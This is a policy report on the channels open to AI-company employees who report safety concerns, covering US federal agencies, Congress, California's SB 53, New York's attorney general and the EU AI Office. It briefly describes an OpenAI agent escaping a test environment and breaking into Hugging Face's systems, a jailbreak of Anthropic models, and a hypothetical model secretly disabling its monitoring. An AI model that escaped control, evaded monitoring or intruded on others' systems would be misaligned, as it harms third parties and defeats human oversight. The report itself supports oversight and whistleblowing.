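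If Ruth had found an unknown hole in hospital software during her tests, Gold Eagle would be a sensible place to report it. But she is worried about a model that could find thousands of such holes for anyone who got round its safeguards. Patching might reduce the damage, though nobody at the clearinghouse has the job of deciding whether her company should release the model.

Choosing an agency would be easier in the less common case where an employee knows of a possible crime with an identifiable victim. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that it was. During those five days, an OpenAI employee who knew the company was responsible could have named the victim and reported a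 possible computer crime to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Whether the intrusion was a crime would depend partly on intent, but it clearly should have been reported to investigators.

### Export controls, and what happened in June 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technologies need an export licence. Its remit clearly covers smuggling chips to China and giving foreign nationals access to controlled technology without permission, so an employee who learns of either could report it there. The bureau has no reward programme, though a bill in Congress would create one. A lawyer's guide in the National Law Review directs people with such information to the Justice Department's pilot reward programme or, if the case involves sanctions, to the Treasury's financial crimes office.

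Nothing in Ruth's case obviously breaks an export rule, but in June 2026 the department used export controls against AI models that were lawfully on the market, for reasons much like hers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes what happened. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models so broadly.

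The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it removed public access to the models everywhere. After two weeks of negotiation, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies and public bodies, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak.

This is the closest thing to a precedent for Ruth's unreleased model, which she thinks outsiders could jailbreak within a day. Officials heard about a weakness and found a power they could use to take the models off the market, although nobody had accused Anthropic of fraud.

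She couldn't rely on this as a precedent, though. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued the government over them. Export controls restrict foreign access, so a company that could verify its users' nationality might keep selling to Americans. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI policy and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He had an interest in looser rules, but it was hard to tell what the government required. White House officials had at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible.

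The way the information reached the government is equally hard to copy. Commerce issued the controls, but the head of one of the world's largest companies gave the warning to the Treasury. A safety tester cannot expect the Treasury Secretary to listen to her, and she would not have known to contact him from any list of agencies' legal powers.

### Members and committees of Congress

Congress is the most flexible choice. A member or a committee can take an interest in almost anything, whether or not it is illegal, and Ruth could describe both of her concerns to the same person. Legislators can question a company in public and call witnesses, and committees can subpoena documents. Legislators can also put pressure on agencies. In August 2026, for example, they began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports.

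Members of Congress can't order a company to hold back a model without passing a law. Their staff may not include anyone who can interpret test logs. No law sets a deadline for a congressional office to acknowledge a private employee's disclosure or report back on it, as the EU directive would for a European authority. The response may depend heavily on who reads the message. Senator Grassley would be an obvious person to try, since he has pressed OpenAI about its agreements and tried in late September to speed his still-pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act through the Senate.

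Only some federal whistleblower laws cover reports to members of Congress. Ruth would need to check whether her report would be covered before telling even a sympathetic senator about the unreleased model.

### How AI expertise came to be scattered

Knowledge of AI is spread across so many agencies in large part because of the June order. The order was mainly about cyberattacks, and it divided the work among departments that already had some part in cybersecurity. It assigned the NSA to make the classified judgement about which models are dangerous, and CISA to defend civilian agencies. It gave the Treasury the clearinghouse, perhaps because Bessent had already taken the lead on the government's response to Mythos. It gave NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role in designing the tests.

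This made some sense for defending computer networks. It is less helpful to someone with a warning about a company, because the officials who can measure a model's hacking ability work in a different department from those who fix the vulnerabilities and those who negotiate with the developer. The White House also consulted its own science and cybersecurity offices when it asked OpenAI in late June to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

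In the autumn the administration leaned towards self-regulation instead. On 29 September the President and six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its layers of control, which include monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, and outside audits. According to a Czech news report, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies have promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and want the independent committee that oversees them to meet by 31 January 2027. Employees might find these people useful to report to, but they would not be government contact points. Because the accord is voluntary, Ruth could not report a breach of it as a violation of law.

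On 4 October Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson lead it with senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The name comes from an order Trump signed on 29 September, which directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, including on their websites (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). An employee who searches a government website for "AI" may therefore miss a relevant contact.

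The task force's job is to coordinate policy, although it looks like the missing central office. In an announcement quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, Trump said it would handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not list those companies' employees.

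By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It had not settled how far the law should require this. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. The task force's report to the President is due around February 2027. Even if it recommends such a duty, companies would have to report incidents, but their employees would not gain a channel for doing so themselves.

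The Justice Department has since formed its own task force to coordinate its AI cases. The task force targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the founding memorandum makes the new body the department's "principal point of contact" with the White House task force. The government now has official points of contact between companies and CAISI, and between prosecutors and the White House, but an employee with something to disclose has to start elsewhere.

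### Where Ruth's two concerns could go

The table sets out the options for Ruth's two concerns.

| Recipient | Way in for an employee | Ability to judge a model | The false test account | The unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Tips, anonymous through a lawyer | Fraud unit for new technologies | Yes, if it misled investors | Only if the company hid a major risk from investors |
| Justice Department | Several whistleblower programmes | Task force of prosecutors and investigators | Yes, if it was a criminal fraud or cheated the government | No, without a crime |
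| FTC | Ordinary complaint or letter | Mainly consumer protection | Yes, if it misled customers | Doubtful before release |
| OSHA | Retaliation complaints | None | Only if the company punishes her for reporting it | No |
| CAISI | No stated role in employee disclosures | Evaluates frontier models | Could check it but not punish it | Could assess it but not stop it |
| NSA and CISA | Arrangements for developers and for software flaws | Classified cyberattack tests | No clear role | Could assess it if the company agrees |
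| Commerce export bureau | Reports of export violations | Part of the same department as CAISI | No | Possibly, on a disputed legal basis |
| Congress | Any member or committee | Depends on the staff | Can question the company | Can question the company |

Ruth could report the false account to several agencies because the company may have deceived several groups with the same statement. The SEC handles deception of investors, the Justice Department deception of government buyers, and the FTC deception of other customers. If the company has raised money from investors, the SEC looks like the best place to start for most people in Ruth's position, since it lets them report anonymously and offers some protection. Her lawyer could also send the evidence to the Justice Department.

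Having several agencies to approach is still not as good as having one that is clearly responsible, because officials at each could reasonably think the matter belonged to another. Ruth might hear nothing from any of them and not know whether they had rejected her evidence or were each waiting for another agency to act.

No agency has clear jurisdiction over the unreleased model, because agencies mostly enforce rules and no federal rule forbids a company from building a model like this one or releasing it with weak safeguards. CAISI and the NSA might understand Ruth's warning but be unable to act on it. The Commerce Department might be able to act, but only if senior officials were willing to repeat an experiment they abandoned within weeks.

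She could put both concerns into a single disclosure to the SEC and hope that someone there passes on the part about the unreleased model. The trade-secret immunity should cover the logs behind the false account, but the results on the unreleased model are riskier to include, because an SEC lawyer might see them as irrelevant to what the company told investors. She has a much better argument for including them if the company is raising money on the promise of that model, so she should find out whether it is, and talk to a lawyer, before she sends anything.

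## What contact points have California and New York set up?

No federal office clearly expects to hear from AI employees, but the attorneys general of California and New York do. A 2025 California law protects some employees who report AI dangers to the state's attorney general. In September 2026, New York's attorney general publicly invited AI workers to come forward. Each state also has a second office that collects reports of AI accidents, so an employee could easily choose the wrong one.

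### Which employees California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts new duties on companies and adds whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

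A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about the results. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and it may not make materially false statements about the risks or about whether it is following the framework.

These duties help employees because California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large frontier developer to quietly drop its safety promises, which might not have broken any law before. An accountant who finds out can report it, just as a safety researcher can.

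SB 53 also protects reports of danger that involve no violation, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that it is unclear how many people this definition covers. It could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. It could also be limited to the safety team, or even to the team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to safety will count, but a court may have to decide.

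Ruth should qualify because she runs safety tests, but a colleague who trains the model and sees the same results might not. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year, and must make sure that employees acknowledge the written version. If a company asks an employee to acknowledge such a notice, that is good evidence that it considers her covered.

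Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, though LawAI thinks some who work full-time for one company could argue in court that they are really employees. This is a serious gap because AI companies often use outsiders to test their models. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider, would probably have had no protection under either law.

### How bad the danger has to be

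The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must come from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

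Under the law, the harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that no comparable state law sets such a threshold. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate events might also fall outside the definition. The threshold is hard to apply because no safety test can show that a model would injure 51 people rather than 40. This is less of a problem in court, where an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the threshold is met. It may still deter people who doubt their own judgement, as many respondents to AIWI's survey did.

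The condition about human oversight is a bigger obstacle for Ruth than the number. She fears that people will use the unreleased model for cyberattacks, and LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding any attack that a human directs, however large. On that reading, a model that would shut down a city's hospitals is a catastrophic risk only if it would do so unprompted, rather than at a criminal's request.

Ruth's lawyer could reply that a criminal who types in a target and leaves the rest to the model is not providing meaningful oversight. That would be a decent argument if her logs show the model carrying out whole attacks by itself, but a poor one if they only show it giving good advice.

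Ruth may do better to look for a violation of the company's own framework. Suppose the company promised there not to sell a model with strong hacking abilities until the model's safeguards can withstand determined outsiders. If the company is a large frontier developer, releasing the model without those safeguards would break state law. That violation might not happen until the release, but the framework must also cover how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, so the company may already have skipped a step. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Ruth should therefore save a copy of the published framework and read it before she does anything else.

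The framework also matters for the false account of the current model. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement about helping human attackers may not be "about" that risk as the law defines it. A separate ban, which applies only to large frontier developers, covers false statements about how they carry out their frameworks. If the framework includes the cyberattack tests, a false report of their results fits that ban well. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, but Ruth's logs are evidence against that defence.

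Even finding out whether SB 53 applies to a company can take inside knowledge. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to qualify as a large developer. Other companies have probably passed the threshold since then with newer models.

### Who can receive the report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the California Attorney General, "a federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem.

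SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority". In ordinary English, the term would include both the SEC and CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. Under that reading, Ruth could send CAISI her results on the unreleased model and keep her protection if the danger met the threshold. LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress, so a covered employee with no violation to report might not be protected if they went to a senator. The law does not expressly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

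Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. But LawAI points out that nothing expressly stops the company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which would be easier if only a few people had access to the channel.

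Under SB 53, an employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel as intended, lose her job when the company identified her, and have no claim under the law.

### The Office of Emergency Services portal

Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, and the public can report them too. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which leads to the reporting portal, states that both groups can submit reports confidentially, but it doesn't mention employees or retaliation. An employee looking for a California AI reporting form could easily find this portal and assume it was meant for her.

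A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone tampering with or stealing it. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Only the deception can count before anyone has been hurt. The company must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

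SB 53 does not list Cal OES among the recipients for covered employees' disclosures. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code partly fills this gap because it protects disclosures to any "government or law enforcement agency", which includes Cal OES (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). However, it protects only reports of suspected violations.

The protection can therefore depend on when the employee reports. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that one of its models has been secretly switching off its monitoring software, and an employee reports this through the Cal OES portal on 5 March. The company has until 16 March to file its own report, so it hasn't yet broken the 15-day rule. Unless the employee has reason to suspect some other violation, she may have no protection. If she instead reports it on 20 March, with good reason to think that the company hasn't filed its report,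 she is reporting a violation and section 1102.5 protects her.

An employee may not know whether her company has filed a report. LawAI sees a benefit in this uncertainty, because it gives companies a reason to tell their staff about the reports they make, if only to avoid unnecessary complaints to the Attorney General.

The table shows which employees SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect, assuming that they have reasonable cause for what they believe.

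| What the employee reports | To the Attorney General | To Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| A false safety statement or a broken framework | Any employee | Any employee |
| An incident that the company failed to report in time | Any employee | Any employee |
| An incident that the company still has time to report | Covered employees, if there is a catastrophic danger | Nobody, unless there is another violation |
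| A danger with no incident and no violation | Covered employees, if the danger is catastrophic | Nobody |

The Attorney General is at least as safe a choice as Cal OES in every row. By law, Cal OES must review reports from companies but only "may" review reports from the public, so it could leave an employee's message unread. Ruth has no incident to report, so she should not use the portal.

Trade secrets are another reason to prefer the Attorney General. *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, a California state agency's guide archived in 2019, warns that state law doesn't protect private-sector employees whose disclosures reveal a trade secret. SB 53's protection for covered employees has no such exception, and it applies to violations of SB 53 as well as to dangers. The federal immunity for trade secrets may stop the company from suing Ruth over the logs, but immunity from a lawsuit doesn't protect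 her from being fired. She would be wise to rely on her rights as a covered employee, which she can do if she reports to the Attorney General but not if she reports to Cal OES.

### What the California Attorney General does with a report

California opened an existing hotline to covered employees instead of creating the dedicated AI hotline or office that some had proposed before SB 53 passed. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* shows that the hotline takes calls about possible violations of state or federal law, and about companies that breach their duties to shareholders, investors or employees. A workplace notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations lists the number, 1-800-952-5225.

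The Attorney General must refer each call to "the appropriate government authority". For a violation of SB 53's company duties, that should be the Attorney General's own office, because only the Attorney General can sue over those violations. It isn't obvious where to refer a call about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it doesn't require the recipients to act.

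LawAI concludes that Cal OES has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in without a violation. It adds that both offices need access to specialists who can evaluate the reports they receive. Ruth's warning about the unreleased model could pass through several offices in Sacramento and end up with a federal agency that can't act on it either.

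LawAI also criticises California for not requiring confidentiality or anonymity when employees report to the state, but this is too harsh on the hotline. Section 1102.7, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires officials to keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so the company cannot obtain them through a records request. But section 1102.7 does not require confidentiality during any investigation that follows, when an employee might need it most.

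Unlike the EU directive, SB 53 sets no deadline for officials to acknowledge a report or explain what happened to it. A covered employee is entitled to monthly updates if she reports through her company's internal channel, but not if she reports to the state.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed, and Cal OES must publish one about incidents. The law doesn't require the Attorney General to say how many reports led to an investigation. Because the summary must also protect employees' confidentiality, it may contain very little if only a few people have reported. Employees would learn even from a bare count whether anyone else is using the route.

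California offers stronger protection against retaliation. A covered employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. This standard should help employees in disputes like the one over OpenAI's firing of a safety executive in January 2026. Judges can also order temporary relief while a case continues, and they must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

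The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is too small to matter much to a large frontier developer. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the whistleblower is more likely to deter retaliation. It also notes that the protection does not cover relatives. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI, an employee may worry about her husband's job as well as her own.

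### New York's invitation to AI workers

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). The alert directed them to her office's whistleblower portal, where they can report anonymously. It invited reports from any worker with relevant inside knowledge and did not name a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

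This shows AI employees in New York that an official wants to hear from them. It is close to the official assurance that one respondent to AIWI's survey wanted, and James could give it without a new law.

It is less clear whether the invitation covers dangers that are legal. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) quotes the phrase "dangerous and potentially illegal activity" from the alert, but Gurrieri's summary has "or" instead of "and". If the activity has to be both, Ruth's unreleased model may not qualify. She could still fill in the form without passing a legal test, and the office would probably read her report. However, it may be limited in what it can do next, because its job is to enforce the law.

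The office introduced the portal in 2019, before it issued the alert. Users then had to download Tor, software that hides where an internet connection comes from, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019). Each user received a code for exchanging private messages with the office about their complaint. If the portal still works this way, it addresses one of the main weaknesses of anonymous reports, that investigators can't ask questions. An official could ask Ruth which version of the model produced a log, and she could answer without giving her name. She would still need to be careful about what she sent, because the company may know how few people have seen that log.

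James can act on some reports without an AI law. Her office can enforce New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and it has broad civil powers over fraud, hacking and breaches of privacy. It can also bring civil claims under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. So if another AI agent broke into an outside company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, an employee who knew about it could reasonably report it to her office. The Legal 500 reports that a few states have filed or are considering cases about AI agents' intrusions into other people's websites. State attorneys general have mostly relied on general consumer protection law in AI cases so far.

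### The new enforcement unit

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It appears to be the first state enforcement team that works only on AI, according to The Legal 500. The unit will lead enforcement of New York's AI laws, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) adds that it will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology.

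ASSET could become the recipient Ruth has lacked, one with some understanding of AI and the power to take a company to court. In late November, though, the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it. Lawyers could handle the false account alone, but to judge how dangerous the unreleased model is, they would need help from people who have tested such models. It isn't yet clear how many of these people ASSET will have. It would make sense for the unit to read what AI workers send through the portal, but neither law firm's account lists that among the unit's duties.

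### What the RAISE Act left out

ASSET will rely mainly on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed the final version in March 2026 after negotiations with legislators brought it closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm, and require companies to follow their published frameworks and not to lie about them. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so it should apply to a Californian company with customers there.

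The May 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act would have banned large developers from retaliating against employees who told their employer or the Attorney General about a "substantial risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, has no such section. Lawmakers may have thought that the state's general labour law already protected employees from this retaliation, and it does protect many of them.

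The act sends incident reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise mostly supervises banks and insurers. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days in California. The public can report suspected incidents too. As in California, officials must review the companies' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. They must consider sharing reports with Attorney General James but don't have to share them, so an employee who wrote to this office by mistake could not count on her message reaching James.

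New York's office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act, according to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, about what the federal government spends each year on CAISI. Large developers will also have to help pay the running costs.

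Every large developer must give DIGIT the names of three people who can answer the state's questions, but the act doesn't require DIGIT to name a contact for employees. DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in January 2028, will cover safety incidents but don't have to cover what whistleblowers told the Attorney General, whereas California will disclose more about what its whistleblowers report.

### How New York protects people who report danger

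New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in almost every way. The New York State Legislature's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects reports of anything an employee reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or limit how the harm can happen. Someone in New York with Ruth's evidence wouldn't have to argue whether a criminal was supervising the model. The law also covers former employees and individual contractors, including many of the outside testers whom California leaves out.

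The list of recipients is just as wide. It includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, police, and any federal, state or local agency, along with the people who work for elected bodies and courts. An employee who goes to DIGIT instead of the Attorney General, or to a senator instead of the SEC, may reach someone who can't help, but she doesn't lose her protection.

Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to raise the problem with a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix it. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act, or that the company would destroy evidence. There are also exceptions for danger to children and for threats of physical harm.

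Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first anyway, so the condition will often make little difference to them. But it can expose someone who reports through an anonymous portal. If Ruth complained to her manager in writing and the Attorney General's questions arrived a month later, the company would suspect her. If she skipped the complaint to stay anonymous and the company identified her anyway, she would have to convince a court that one of the exceptions applied.

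New York's protections are also weaker than California's once a dispute reaches court. Under Section 740, an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, and it doesn't need the clear and convincing evidence that SB 53 requires. An employee has two years to sue and can win her job back, lost pay and, if the company acted maliciously or wilfully, punitive damages. The court can make her pay the employer's legal fees if it finds that her case had no basis.

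### Where Ruth would go in each state

Ruth works in California, so she should start with the California Attorney General for both concerns. She should explain that her job is testing for these risks, which makes her a covered employee. She should also identify the parts of the framework she thinks the company has broken, so that the office has a possible violation to investigate in addition to the danger she reports.

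She could also report the false account to New York. Section 1102.5 protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", which doesn't obviously exclude another state's agencies. James could investigate the account as a possible fraud now, and ASSET could apply the RAISE Act to false statements the company makes after the act takes effect.

Sending the results on the unreleased model to New York would be riskier. The Attorney General in SB 53 is California's, and James is not a federal authority. Section 740, a New York employment law, may not help someone who works in California. If Ruth accepted New York's public invitation to report, she could therefore lose the protection she would have had in California, and if she used the portal, anonymity might be her only protection.

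If she worked in New York instead, she could report both concerns through the portal after telling a supervisor, or without telling one if she had a good reason. She would need DIGIT only if an incident had occurred.

California's arrangement is harder to undo, because a future attorney general can't remove a right that is in a statute. New York's invitation depends on who is attorney general, though section 740 would remain in force without it. I expect New York's public request to help an employee who doesn't know whom to contact more than a clause in California's Labor Code would, because she is more likely to hear about it.

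California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide for civil penalties after a violation, but neither lets the attorney general block the release of a dangerous model. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

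## How does the European Union's dedicated AI channel work?

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool is a website where people who work for or with AI companies can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, opened it on 24 November 2025. The office enforces the Act against companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has let the Commission test such a model, fine its maker, and restrict or end its sale in the EU, a power that the attorneys general of California and New York lack.

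### From the form to an answer

Suppose Ruth has a colleague, Jonas, who does the same job in the company's Paris office. Jonas discovers that the company skipped a risk assessment before releasing a model.

People can use the tool if they have a professional connection to the company they are reporting. According to the Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), this includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers, so an outside tester such as Nathan Labenz could probably use the tool too.

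The skipped assessment clearly belongs in this channel because it is a suspected breach of the Act. It is less clear whether a danger that breaks no rule belongs there too. At launch, the AI Office also welcomed information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The European Commission now describes the tool as a place to report "harmful practices or other violations" of the Act, which sounds narrower because "other" implies that the harmful practices are also violations. An employee can still report a lawful danger, but the office may decide it has no power to deal with it.

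Whistleblowers can write to the channel in any official EU language and attach documents. They can stay anonymous and still use a secure inbox, where officials post questions and updates on the case.

According to AIWI's account of the office's confidentiality policy, three designated staff members receive every report and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. A small team means fewer people who could leak a name, but it could fall behind if many reports arrived at once. The office has not said whether any of the three can interpret a safety test. They can turn to the office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in July 2026 according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and to a panel of 60 independent scientists that supports the office's enforcement work.

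According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), he should get confirmation within seven working days. Within fourteen working days, the office should tell him whether the case falls within its powers. It should tell him what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The fourteen-day answer is especially useful to someone who isn't sure they have picked the right office, because they find out in about three weeks instead of three months.

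If the case belongs elsewhere, the AI Office refers it to the right authority in a member state. It also advises employees on whether the channel suits a particular concern. That could help people like the AIWI survey respondents who doubted their own judgement, although an official can give only limited advice about a concern the employee hasn't yet described.

Most of these promises copy the Whistleblower Directive, whose deadlines bind authorities in the member states. AIWI says the AI Office adopted the directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily, and that no EU-level body had done so before. The office deserves credit for this, but because it wrote the policy itself, it could revise it.

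### Two complaint channels that are not anonymous

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, either of which an employee could mistake for the whistleblower tool. The AI Act's distinction between models and systems helps to tell them apart. A model is the trained software that can do many tasks, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications.

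The AI Act Complaint Tool is for complaints about AI systems. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that anyone can use it, including consumers, companies and campaign groups. But the European Commission requires complainants to give their names and contact details, and doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties of companies that make AI models. If Jonas used this form to report the skipped risk assessment, he would identify himself to the AI Office through a channel that doesn't take his kind of report.

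The other channel is for businesses that build products on somebody else's model. They can complain that the model's maker has broken Articles 53 to 55, for example by withholding technical documentation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells them to email a signed form and explain why they qualify. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes a file. The company under complaint can also see the file to defend itself. A business may accept that in a commercial dispute, but it would put an employee's job at risk.

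| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the company | Models, and systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |
| AI Act Complaint Tool | Anyone | Systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Businesses building on another company's model | The model maker's duties | No |
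| National authorities | Depends on the country | Most other systems | Depends on the country |

### Do several channels bring back the confusion?

CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes that the right channel depends on the type of system and the rule that someone may have broken. Few employees know which type of system or which rule is involved.

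The AI Office supervises a system if one company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the model it runs on. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as some that the AI Office would otherwise supervise, such as those used by banks and the police.

An employee might work for a recruitment firm whose software ranks job applicants using another company's model. If the software breaks the Act, her national authority is responsible for enforcement. If the model's maker failed to supply documentation, the AI Office is responsible, and her firm can complain under its own name. It may also be that nobody has broken a rule yet, because the EU has postponed its detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, to December 2027.

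Most member states missed the August 2025 deadline for setting up bodies to oversee high-risk systems, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026). Germany passed its law only in July 2026. The law, published in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the federal network regulator a central complaints office, which must forward complaints that belong to another authority and tell the complainant where they went. This is sensible, but Germany's general reporting office for whistleblowers is in a different agency, the Federal Office of Justice.

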